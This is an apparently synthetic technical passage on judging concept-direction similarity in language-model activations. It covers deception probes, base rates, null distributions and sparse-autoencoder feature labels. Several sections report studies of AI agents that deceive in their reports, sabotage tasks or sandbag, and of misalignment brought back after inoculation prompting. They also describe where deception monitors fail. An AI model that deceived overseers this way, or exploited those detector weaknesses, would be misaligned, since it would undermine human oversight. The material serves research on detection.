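A researcher may also want to know which of many concepts is most active in a text. Raw cosines are misleading for this because each concept has its own typical range. Scherbakov and colleagues standardise them into z-scores, using each concept's mean and standard deviation over a reference set. For example, if two concepts both have a standard deviation of 0.02, a cosine of 0.10 is unusually high for the one with a mean of 0.02 (z = 4), while a cosine of 0.15 is ordinary for the one with a mean of 0.14 (z = 0.5). Standardising doesn't change the order of the texts when the search covers one concept at one layer.

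The reference set determines what a high score means. To follow coding agents over many turns, Scherbakov and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation from all the tokens the model wrote in the same episode. This shows when a concept rises or falls within the episode. But an agent that deceived equally from start to finish would have an average z-score of 0, like an agent that never deceived. The reference set for finding deceptive episodes should consist of other, ordinary episodes.

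### A retrieval test with 1,036 concepts

In the retrieval test by Scherbakov and colleagues, a language model judged the top 128 texts for each side, or pole, of every concept pair in the chat and web collections. It accepted a text if at least one passage marked by the search clearly expressed the right pole.

| Verified examples per pair | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
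| At least 1 | 1,036 | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| At least 16 | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,030 |
| At least 64 | 920 | 934 | 953 |

These counts use whichever collection gave more examples. An example of either pole counts, so a pair could qualify with texts about only one pole, such as truthfulness. Within a single collection, 1,000 to 1,027 pairs had at least one verified example of each pole, depending on the run, and the other 9 to 36 did not.

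The coverage figures are also of little use for judging precision, the share of results that are correct. Each pair had up to 256 candidates per collection, so 16 verified examples could mean a precision of only 6%. Depending on the model, 83 to 116 pairs had fewer than 64 verified examples, or less than about 25%, even in their better collection. The average was much higher, with 49 to 54% of candidates accepted overall, or about 63 to 69 of the 128 texts for each pole.

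Whether 50% is good depends on how common the concept is. Broad contrasts of style, such as formality and casualness, produced the most verified examples, but a random web passage is also quite likely to be formal. Specialised code and adversarial safety behaviours produced the fewest examples, perhaps because they are rare in these collections. For a concept found in one text in a thousand, 50% would be 500 times the rate expected by chance. Checking random texts with the same judge would show how much the search adds for each concept, and how often the judge accepts a passage just because the search marked it.

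A keyword search would be another useful baseline. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a classifier using only words and word pairs separated the English stories for the two poles with a median AUROC of 0.986. It reached 0.834 for truthfulness and lying, leaving more room for activations to outperform words than for most concepts.

The test doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant texts that the search finds. Suppose 64 of the 128 results are correct, a precision of 50%. Recall is then 64% if the collection contains 100 relevant texts, but 5% if it contains 1,280, which is 1% of the collection.

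To estimate recall, a researcher could check a random sample of the texts below the cutoff. This takes a lot of reading when the concept is rare. A researcher who read 3,000 of these texts and found none deceptive could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that less than about 0.1% of the texts below the cutoff are deceptive. In a collection of 128,000, that could still be almost 128 texts, twice as many as the search found. Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff would help if the missed texts are concentrated there.

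### Predicting which prompts bring back misbehaviour

Similarity scores are easier to evaluate when researchers can measure the behaviour directly. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, using models they had fine-tuned on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out after training.

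The bad behaviour can return when a new prompt resembles the training context. The inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. Kwon and colleagues tested whether similarity could predict how much of the bad behaviour each of 18 system prompts brought back. The prompts included "You give risky advice" and "You write secure code".

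For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token before the model's answer and computed its cosine with the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They did not centre or whiten the activations. They then averaged the cosines over a set of questions separate from those used to measure behaviour. As a baseline, they used a text-embedding model to compare each prompt's wording with the inoculation prompt. These are the rank correlations between similarity and the rate of the behaviour:

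| Behaviour and model | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The last two rows come from models trained to write in capitals with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses". Text embeddings probably fail here because "Do not write in uppercase" is about the same subject as the training instruction but means the opposite. "Write like a royal herald" has little in common with the training instruction, but could well lead a model to write in capitals.

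The comparison somewhat favours activations, because Kwon and colleagues tried many layers and reported the one with the highest correlation, while the text embeddings had no such choice. They say they chose the layer on held-out prompts, but they list only one set of 18, so it's unclear how separate the selection was from the test. With 18 prompts and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error is roughly 0.09. Picking the best layer might add about 0.1 to the correlation, which is less than the activations' leads of 0.22 and 0.26 over text embeddings. Using five fine-tuning datasets doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all five share the same 18 prompts. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half would be a cleaner comparison.

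Raw cosine can rank prompts this well despite anisotropy because a shared offset hardly changes the order of activations with similar lengths. Every prompt also comes with the same questions, and the activation always comes from the same place in the chat format, so rogue dimensions that respond to punctuation or position should have nearly the same value for all 18 prompts.

A collection of 128,000 chats doesn't have this protection, because its texts differ in length, language, format and subject. The result supports using raw cosine to compare carefully matched prompts, but not to search a mixed collection. Because the result is a correlation, it also doesn't show that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

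### Similarity scores and trained probes

A difference-of-means direction used to score texts is already a simple probe. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate to separate labelled examples. It can give less weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means can't do. Both methods need the same kind of labelled texts.

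| Test | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive facts like those in training, last token | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| High-stakes conversations, average over tokens | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Four kinds of lies, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Four kinds of lies, Gemma-2-27B | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The first two rows are AUROCs from Bajwa and Poesio, and the others are averages from *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Logistic regression scores slightly higher in each row, but it can also fit quirks of its training data more closely. On new deception data, Bajwa and Poesio's last-token logistic probe fell to 0.571, while the difference of means reached 0.696. Averaging over tokens raised logistic regression to 0.722.

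The kind of lie matters more than the choice of method. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on facts that a model stated after being told to be honest or deceptive. Their averaged difference-of-means direction scored 0.992 on a dataset where, as in training, only the system prompt differed between honest and deceptive examples. On role-playing scenarios where the answers differed, none of the five probes scored above 0.706.

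In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the Mistral detectors did worst when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, and the difference of means had 0.14 to 0.19. These scores are far below 0.5, which means the detectors usually ranked honest answers above the lies. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 to 0.95. These lies could therefore be detected from the model's activations, but the direction learned from other lies pointed the wrong way. Centring or removing hubs is unlikely to fix that.

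In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why probes fail on new data. They trained a logistic regression probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Restricting the probe to about 15 selected principal components raised these scores to about 0.93 and 0.83.

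They selected those components using labelled examples of the new deception, so a researcher without such labels may not be able to match this result. Keeping the same number of components with the highest variance worked much worse. When a language model chose components by reading example texts, without the new labels, the probe reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Larger models and training sets may help. Bajwa and Poesio note that a 2025 probe from Apollo Research reached 0.964 on the role-playing data with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a large set of falsehoods and tested them on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps taken after the misbehaviour began than a language model reading the transcript did. For the 397-billion-parameter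 Qwen3.5, one probe led by 25 to 28 percentage points. When there are many varied examples of the relevant kind of deception, a trained probe is a better choice than a plain similarity score.

### When deception is rare

Even a good detector returns mostly false matches if deceptive texts are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 texts are deceptive, and a search finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It returns 80 deceptive texts and 999 honest ones, so its precision is 80/1,079, or about 7%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps a great deal, if recall can stay the same:

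| False-positive rate | Deceptive texts found | Honest texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

A search with 7% precision can still be useful. It reduces the reading from 100,000 texts to 1,079 and keeps 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. But the number of flagged texts would be a very poor estimate of the number of deceptive texts.

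AUROC doesn't show this problem because it averages over all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of honest texts score above a deceptive one, which is about 2,100 texts in this example. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore also reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which it describes as more important when monitoring is costly. Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high when deception is rare.

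In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with exactly that AUROC to detect false claims in the reports of AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. They tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini models, using activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe found only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it found 21, and at 5% it found all of them. With the probe's recall at the 1% false-positive rate, the search in the example would return 19 deceptive texts and 999 honest ones.

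Those false-positive rates are per turn, while recall is per run. The agents averaged 16 turns, so a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs if false alarms were independent. The true share was probably much lower. If the AUROC compares whole runs, and 81% of deceptive runs scored below the threshold, then at most about 2.6% of honest runs can have scored above it. A per-turn rate can therefore be a poor guide to how many runs someone will have to read.

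The same issue arises with tokens. *Did you lie?* (2026) could replicate the published performance of the Apollo Research probe only by following Apollo's code where it appeared to differ from Apollo's paper. The paper described a threshold that 1% of honest texts would exceed, but the code set it at the 99th percentile of single-token scores. Scores averaged over a text vary less than single-token scores, so the share of honest texts above such a threshold might be far below 1%. To control how many honest texts a search returns, the threshold has to be set from the scores of whole honest texts, with token scores combined the same way as in the search.

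## Comparing one direction with another

The cosine similarity between two directions is weaker evidence than it looks for claims about how the two concepts are related in a model. Suppose that the directions for lying and sycophancy have a cosine similarity of 0.2 in a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers. A researcher might conclude that the model represents the two concepts as related, or that it uses some of the same mechanisms for both. If the similarity were close to 0, the researcher might instead conclude that the concepts are independent, so that suppressing one would not affect the other.

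### A null distribution that keeps the model's covariance

If directions were spread evenly through the space, a cosine of 0.2 would be 12.8 standard deviations from zero. But concept directions come from activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. To see how this affects chance similarity, let a and b be two independent random directions with mean zero and the same covariance matrix Σ. For a fixed a, the squared dot product (a·b)² averages aᵀΣa. Averaging this over a gives tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of each direction averages tr(Σ). If the lengths don't vary much, then

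variance of the chance cosine ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)²

One divided by this variance is the effective dimension. When the variance is the same in every direction, the effective dimension equals d, which gives the earlier standard deviation of 1/√d. If 10 of the 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is only 249, and the standard deviation of the chance cosine is 0.063, four times as large as with an even spread. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.2 is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

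The formula applies directly to difference-of-means directions that contain only noise. Shuffling the labels gives two random groups of n texts, and the difference between their averages has covariance 2Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance of the texts' activations. The factor 2/n changes the direction's length but not its cosine with any other vector. In practice, it is easier to shuffle the labels in both datasets, rebuild both directions, record their cosine and repeat this a thousand times. This also shows the shape of the cosine's distribution, which may be far from normal when a few dimensions dominate the variance.

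Using the formula instead requires enough texts. With n activations, the measured effective dimension D′ is related to the true one, D, by roughly 1/D′ = 1/D + 1/n. If D is 500, 100 texts would give a D′ of about 83, and chance similarities would look larger than they are.

Shuffled labels can show whether two directions share more than noise, but most pairs of real concepts may pass that test simply because both are good or both are bad. Among the 1,036 directions from Scherbakov and colleagues, the largest shared component runs from bad to good and accounts for 23 to 25% of the total squared length, depending on the model. A direction lying entirely along this component would have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.49 with the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for earning versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this component, and the direction for collaboration versus sabotage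 has a cosine of 0.87. If the two directions had nothing else in common, their cosine with each other would still be 0.78.

So a claim that two concepts are specially related needs a comparison with other concepts from the same set. The study includes one for whole families of concepts. The 42 concepts in a family about honesty and owning up to mistakes have an average cosine of 0.65 in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. This comparison is partly circular because an algorithm formed the families by grouping directions with high cosines. The same 42 concepts' averages of 0.62 in Llama and 0.65 in Gemma are more convincing because the grouping didn't use those models.

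### The cosines of faithfulness vectors

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue could be a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a piece of grading code or a tip obtained through unauthorised access. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. For each cue, the researchers computed a direction by taking the mean activation over responses that mentioned the cue and subtracting the mean over responses that ignored it. They then added this direction to the model's activations to see if the model would mention the cue more often.

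In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for three of the cues had cosines of 0.49, 0.65 and 0.82 with each other. The direction for the grading code had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the other three. The paper compares these with a chance level of 0 ± 0.02, which comes from 1/√d, and describes the first three as aligned and the fourth as unaligned. But on that scale, −0.20 is about 12 standard deviations from zero, so the fourth direction should count as strongly opposed to the others. This is how many standard deviations from zero each cosine would be with different effective dimensions:

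| Effective dimension | Chance standard deviation | Cosine of −0.20 | Cosine of 0.49 | Cosine of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,840 (even spread) | 0.016 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 50.8 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The paper's description fits an effective dimension of about 50, at which the three directions stand out and the fourth doesn't. If the effective dimension were 10, only the cosine of 0.82 would be clearly unusual. Both values are plausible, since the directions from Scherbakov and colleagues had an effective dimension of 10.3, while the layer outputs that Patrawala and colleagues sampled from Llama used several hundred dimensions. The effective dimension for these Gemma responses has to be measured on the responses themselves.

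The directions also come from different layers, with the three similar ones from layers 12, 15 and 41 and the one for the grading code from layer 7. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such comparisons are valid because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Even so, activations at two layers can have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂, and the variance of the chance cosine then becomes tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂). When the researchers built directions from templated responses and read them all at layer 24, the grading code had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the other cues. It therefore probably differed from them in the first comparison more because of the layer or the responses than because of the cue. However, the templates may have raised these cosines if they used similar wording for every cue.

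All four cues also appeared with the same set of science questions. If the model tends to mention whichever cue it is given when the question is about chemistry, for example, every direction will partly represent chemistry. Shuffling the labels would remove this link along with the real one, so the null distribution would not reveal the problem. Comparing different responses to the same question would avoid it.

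### Noise can make one concept look like two

Two directions for the same concept can have a low cosine because each contains its own sampling error. This is why the directions Scherbakov and colleagues built from only 8 stories per side agreed poorly with each other. They still separated new stories fairly well because the error is spread over many dimensions, so its effects on a new story's score partly cancel out, while the true part of the direction consistently moves the score the right way.

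If the squared length of the error shrinks in proportion to the number of stories n, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is

agreement ≈ 1 / (1 + c/n)

where c is the squared length of the error from a single story on each side, divided by the squared length of the true direction. With 8 stories, the agreement was about 0.43, which gives c ≈ 10.6. The formula then predicts 0.92 for 128 stories, which matches the measured agreement.

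For 500 stories, it predicts an agreement of 0.979, but the measured agreement is 0.994 to 0.995, which implies that c is only about 2.8. This is probably because the comparison kept each story together with its counterpart from the same setup, whereas the smaller samples drew the two sides independently. If so, reaching the same agreement takes almost four times as many unmatched stories as matched ones.

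The same noise lowers the cosine between different concepts. If two directions have agreements r₁ and r₂ with independent copies of themselves, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.5 would thus have a measured cosine of about 0.22 with 8 stories per side. Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂) corrects this if the errors are independent and the agreements aren't so low that the correction becomes unreliable.

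This correction can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low cosine. Zeng and colleagues found that the directions for happy versus sad from text and from images had a cosine of only 0.09 in Emu3.5, a model that generates both. The image direction was noisy, since random halves of the image data gave directions with a cosine somewhere between 0.45 and 0.84. But even if that cosine was 0.45, the correction raises the one between the text and image directions only to about 0.12.

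Scherbakov and colleagues also allowed for noise when they checked that close neighbours were really different directions. They split each concept's stories into halves, computed a direction from each half and measured how well the two agreed. They adjusted this agreement for the full number of stories and compared it with the cosine to the nearest other concept, which they measured between different halves so that shared errors could not inflate it. For example, warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, which corresponds to a sine of 0.33. If the halves for warmth agree at 0.994, the usual adjustment gives 0.997 for the full set, or a sine of 0.08. Empathy is then about four times as far from warmth as noise would explain. The ratio of the two sines was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

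The test treats sampling as the only source of error, but directions also depend on who wrote the stories. Two language models had written them, and the researchers built a separate direction from each writer's work. They did the same for languages and genres, comparing the direction from one group with the direction from all the others:

| Stories behind the two directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.994 to 0.995 |
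| One language and the other four | 0.947 to 0.959 |
| One genre and the other nine | 0.914 to 0.920 |
| One writer and the other | 0.865 to 0.873 |

The warmth and empathy directions, with a cosine of 0.94, are therefore more similar to each other than the two directions for a typical concept are when different models write the stories (0.87). Yet a direction from one writer's stories classified the other writer's stories with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, so the lower cosine doesn't mean that the two directions represent different concepts. A stricter test would check whether the warmth direction from one writer's stories is closer to the other writer's warmth direction than to the other writer's empathy direction.

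Agreement between two methods on the same data is much weaker evidence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its honesty direction from logistic regression closely matches the difference of means from the same responses. When the groups are equal in size and strong regularisation keeps the weights small, logistic regression gives almost exactly the same direction as the difference of means, whatever the texts are about.

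### Shared data can make two concepts look like one

Researchers often build several directions by comparing different kinds of harmful text with the same harmless text. This makes the directions similar even if the harmful texts have nothing in common. Let h₁ and h₂ be the mean activations for violence and fraud, and let s be the mean for the harmless texts. The two directions are h₁ − s and h₂ − s. If the three means are equally far from the overall mean and at right angles to each other as measured from it, they form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions is then 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, only because s is subtracted from both h₁ and h₂.

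In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace compared seven kinds of harmful prompts with the same ordinary instructions at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. Violence, financial crime, drugs and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster, while privacy violations stood apart. The same broad pattern was visible at step 0, before the model had learned anything. An untrained model is a useful baseline because the texts, their vocabulary and the shared contrast set stay the same, but any similarity it shows can't be evidence of a learned concept of harm. The cosines did change considerably during early training, so some of the later structure may be learned.

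A shared offset causes a similar problem when researchers compare whole sets of directions. They may train a sparse autoencoder twice, match each feature to its closest counterpart in the other run, and treat a high cosine as a sign that the features are real. One variant, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of cluster centres in the data. Its inventors reported that it gave more stable features.

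Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found two problems with this result. The first is that the cluster centres all contain the mean activation. Centring reduced their average cosine from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2. Without centring, two runs would therefore seem to agree to some extent even if their features were unrelated.

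The second problem is that every run started from the same cluster centres, so the features matched perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations and gave each run a different random start, the archetypal constraint made the runs agree less. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) to the closest match was about 0.35 with the constraint after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

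### Nested concepts compared with random ones

Some researchers look for more detailed relations, such as whether the direction for a broad concept is contained in the direction for a narrower one. If sandbagging is a kind of deception, we might expect texts about sandbagging to score high on deception. Mathematics is a good area to test this idea because its definitions determine which concepts include which.

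Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built directions for 201 mathematical concepts. These included 97 structures, such as groups and rings, linked in a graph that shows which are special cases of others. Texts about a narrower structure scored above average on the directions for broader ones. They scored 42% as high as texts about the broader structure itself when the two structures were three steps apart in the graph, and 26% as high when they were five steps apart.

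The directions reflected how close two concepts were, but not whether one included the other, so these numbers are not evidence of a hierarchy. In random comparisons with unrelated structures equally far apart in the graph, the nested pair had the higher score only 49 to 55% of the time, depending on the model and layer, which is no better than chance.

A cosine can't show which of two concepts is broader, because it is the same whichever concept comes first. Gangloff's score can change with the order, but for centred directions it is roughly the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the vectors' lengths. Comparing the two orders therefore mostly tests whether narrower concepts have longer vectors. They did in 54 to 59% of pairs, which is also consistent with chance.

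A test of whether concept directions combine in simple ways gave a similar result. For example, a monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, so its direction might be a combination of the directions for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 structures, the best combination of the component concepts' directions explained about 20% of the variance in the structure's direction. Random concepts explained only slightly less, at 12 to 17%.

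Gangloff also replaced the activations with statistics about which words the texts used. These statistics reproduced the relation between similarity and distance in the graph, and the relation disappeared once their contribution was removed from the model's scores. The same baseline would be useful for the directions from Scherbakov and colleagues, who found almost the same pattern of similarities among concepts in three models, with a median rank correlation of 0.987 for each concept's list of cosines. All three models processed the same stories, so some of this agreement could come from the stories' vocabulary.

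The models may represent inclusion even though cosine similarity failed to find it. A probe could tell whether an object belonged to a structure or only to a broader one, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. A difference of means also worked when Gangloff computed it from questions about particular objects, using activations at the object's name. The original directions came from the last token of general texts about each concept. That choice of texts and tokens lost the relation, and no correction to the cosine would have recovered it.

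### Does a high cosine predict transfer?

If two directions had a shared mechanism behind them, steering with one should work where the other works. Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding directions from text while a model generated images, and the reverse. They divided the effect of each transferred direction by the effect of the direction built from the target medium, and called the result recovery. The overall rank correlation between cosine and recovery, 0.38, hides large differences:

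| Model and transfer | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with the transferred direction's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5, text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The researchers note that recovery is unreliable when the target medium's own direction barely works, as in image generation with Emu3.5 and Liquid. The last column avoids this problem by leaving out the division. The two negative correlations then become positive, but two of the strongest positive ones shrink, and only the first row is statistically significant. Each row has just 21 points, from seven concepts at three depths, so it provides less independent evidence than 21 separate concepts would.

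Individual cases can break the pattern completely, with directions transferring well between text and images despite a cosine near zero. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image directions for near versus far have a cosine of 0.03. The text direction had 85% of the image direction's effect on images, and the image direction had 96% of the text direction's effect on text.

Whether these cosines are above chance also depends on the null distribution. Zeng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.03, which is two standard deviations for evenly spread directions. Five of the eight concepts exceed it in UniAR's middle layers. With an effective dimension of 50, the threshold would be 0.28, and only emotion, age and colour would exceed it. That threshold may be too strict because text and images could vary along different dimensions, which would make chance similarities between them smaller.

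The faithfulness vectors of Nguyen and colleagues also show the opposite mismatch, in which directions are similar but steering with them has no reliable effect. The directions from templated responses had an average cosine of 0.88 between cues in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B, but steering reliably made only the 12B model mention the cues more often.

The paper also found that directions trained by gradient descent to make the model mention the cue were almost at right angles to the difference of means, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. It describes their effects on behaviour as comparable. For Gemma-3 12B, this is less striking because the cosines come from science questions, on which the difference of means raised the rate of mentioning the cue by only 6 ± 9 percentage points. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, all four ways of building the direction raised the rate by 24 to 28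 points, which is much better evidence that the choice of method matters little. The cosines between those directions would be worth measuring.

### Right angles and independence

Adding a direction a to an activation doesn't change its component along a perpendicular direction b at that layer, but later layers can change the component along b based on the component along a. Suppose that a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Adding 2a then has no immediate effect on the component along b, but raises it by 1 after the next layer. Whether two directions are independent therefore depends on what the model computes with them, which can't be determined from the angle between them at one layer.

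In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that even if two refusal directions are at right angles, removing one can change how strongly later activations point along the other. They proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged across layers. They found refusal directions that met this criterion, so refusal doesn't seem to depend on a single direction.

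A small cosine can also have a large effect by itself. Gangloff compared each concept's direction with the direction that most strongly makes a model write the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine was only 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in another. Adding an emotion's direction still put the start of its name among the 20 to 60 tokens whose probability rose most, out of many thousands. For technical mathematical terms, where the cosines were mostly around 0.01 to 0.02, the name ranked in the thousands or tens of thousands.

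Two directions with a cosine near zero can still be related to the same behavior. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added concept directions to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Detection was related to a direction that had a cosine of only −0.09 with the refusal direction. Yet when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the model, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that the model had learned to deny having thoughts, so refusal could affect what it reported without changing how the injected concept was represented.

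The same study found that very different directions can work through the same mechanism. The injected concepts activated different features in the layers just after the injection, but these features suppressed the same later features, which normally make the model answer "no". Even opposite directions could have the same effect. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed, subtracted one concept from the other in both orders, and injected each result. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model noticed both differences, although their cosine similarity was −1.

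## Searching a catalogue of labelled features

A researcher has to build a deception direction from labelled texts before searching with it. A sparse autoencoder provides a catalogue of ready-made directions, many with labels such as "deception and betrayal", so the researcher only has to find the right entry. This saves a lot of work, but the search also depends on whether the catalogue contains the concept and whether the label is right.

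### How the catalogue and its labels are made

For an activation x, an SAE computes a strength for every feature, then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions:

strength of feature i: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

rebuilt activation: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these vectors to bring x̂ close to x. It also penalises the total strength, so only a few features fire (have a strength above zero) on any one token. Each feature's encoder vector eᵢ determines when it fires, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activation.

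In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that this works in a large commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest catalogue never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

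Features have no names after training, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature. To score a label, they gave it to the same model with 50 texts on which the feature fired and 50 random texts on which it didn't, and asked the model to identify the texts on which it fired. The average accuracy for an ordinary sparse autoencoder was 0.90.

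A vague label can pass this test. If a feature fires only on code in the programming language Dart, the label "programming" will still separate its texts from most random web pages. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used a harder test, in which a language model writes new texts from the label and the researchers check whether the feature fires on them. They took the default labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, and compared them with labels by stronger models. These are the success rates at two layers of each model:

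| Model | Default labels (GPT-4o-mini) | Labels by GPT-5 | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21% and 28% | 39% and 49% | 40% and 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% and 28% | 54% and 47% | 56% and 50% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% and 16% | 35% and 19% | 44% and 19% |

The features are the same in every column, so the improvement in the first two models comes entirely from better labelling. He and colleagues also trained their own labeller, which reached 27 to 58%, although its training rewarded almost the same thing that the test measures. It relabelled the Dart feature, a real example from Gemma-2-9B. A text written from the default label, which was about coding syntax and web development, didn't make the feature fire at all. A text written from the new label, which named Dart and some of its libraries, made it fire more strongly than any text on record.

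### Searching labels and examples

A label search scores only the words of the label. With the default label, a search for "web development" would wrongly return the Dart feature and a search for "Dart" would miss it, even if the text-embedding model compared query and label perfectly.

A search of labels can't find a feature that has no label, and how often this happens depends on the catalogue. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, looked up the four most prominent features in two sets of training data, using an SAE for Gemma 3 12B. Three had no example texts on Neuronpedia to check a label against, and one of those three also had no label. The fourth was labelled "numbers after quotes", but its examples showed it firing on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophe in "Let's". Four features are too few to estimate an error rate, but anyone studying that data would look up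 these features among the first.

It is also possible to skip the labels and search the example texts directly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this mainly for neurons in image models, and note that the method also applies to SAEs. They represent each neuron by the average embedding of the images that activate it most, and found that about 30 images are enough for a stable average. Text and images share one embedding space, so a text query can be compared with these averages:

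score = cos(query, neuron) − cos(empty query, neuron)

The empty query is the embedding of a text template with no concept filled in. A neuron's score is its cosine with the concept query minus its cosine with the empty query. Suppose one neuron has a cosine of 0.30 with "deception" and 0.28 with the empty query, while another has 0.26 and 0.15. The second neuron ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.02, because the first is similar to almost any text. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the score equals the dot product of the neuron's vector with (query − empty query), so the subtraction removes what all queries have in common, much as a difference of means removes a shared offset.

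For an SAE trained on text, this method would avoid errors made in summarising the examples. But if a feature fires on two unrelated subjects, the average of its examples may be far from both. The search still depends on the strongest examples, and a feature can fire on quite different texts at lower strengths.

### Running a prompt to see what fires

Templeton and colleagues mainly searched for features by running a prompt about the concept and looking at which features activated most strongly. The top five features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

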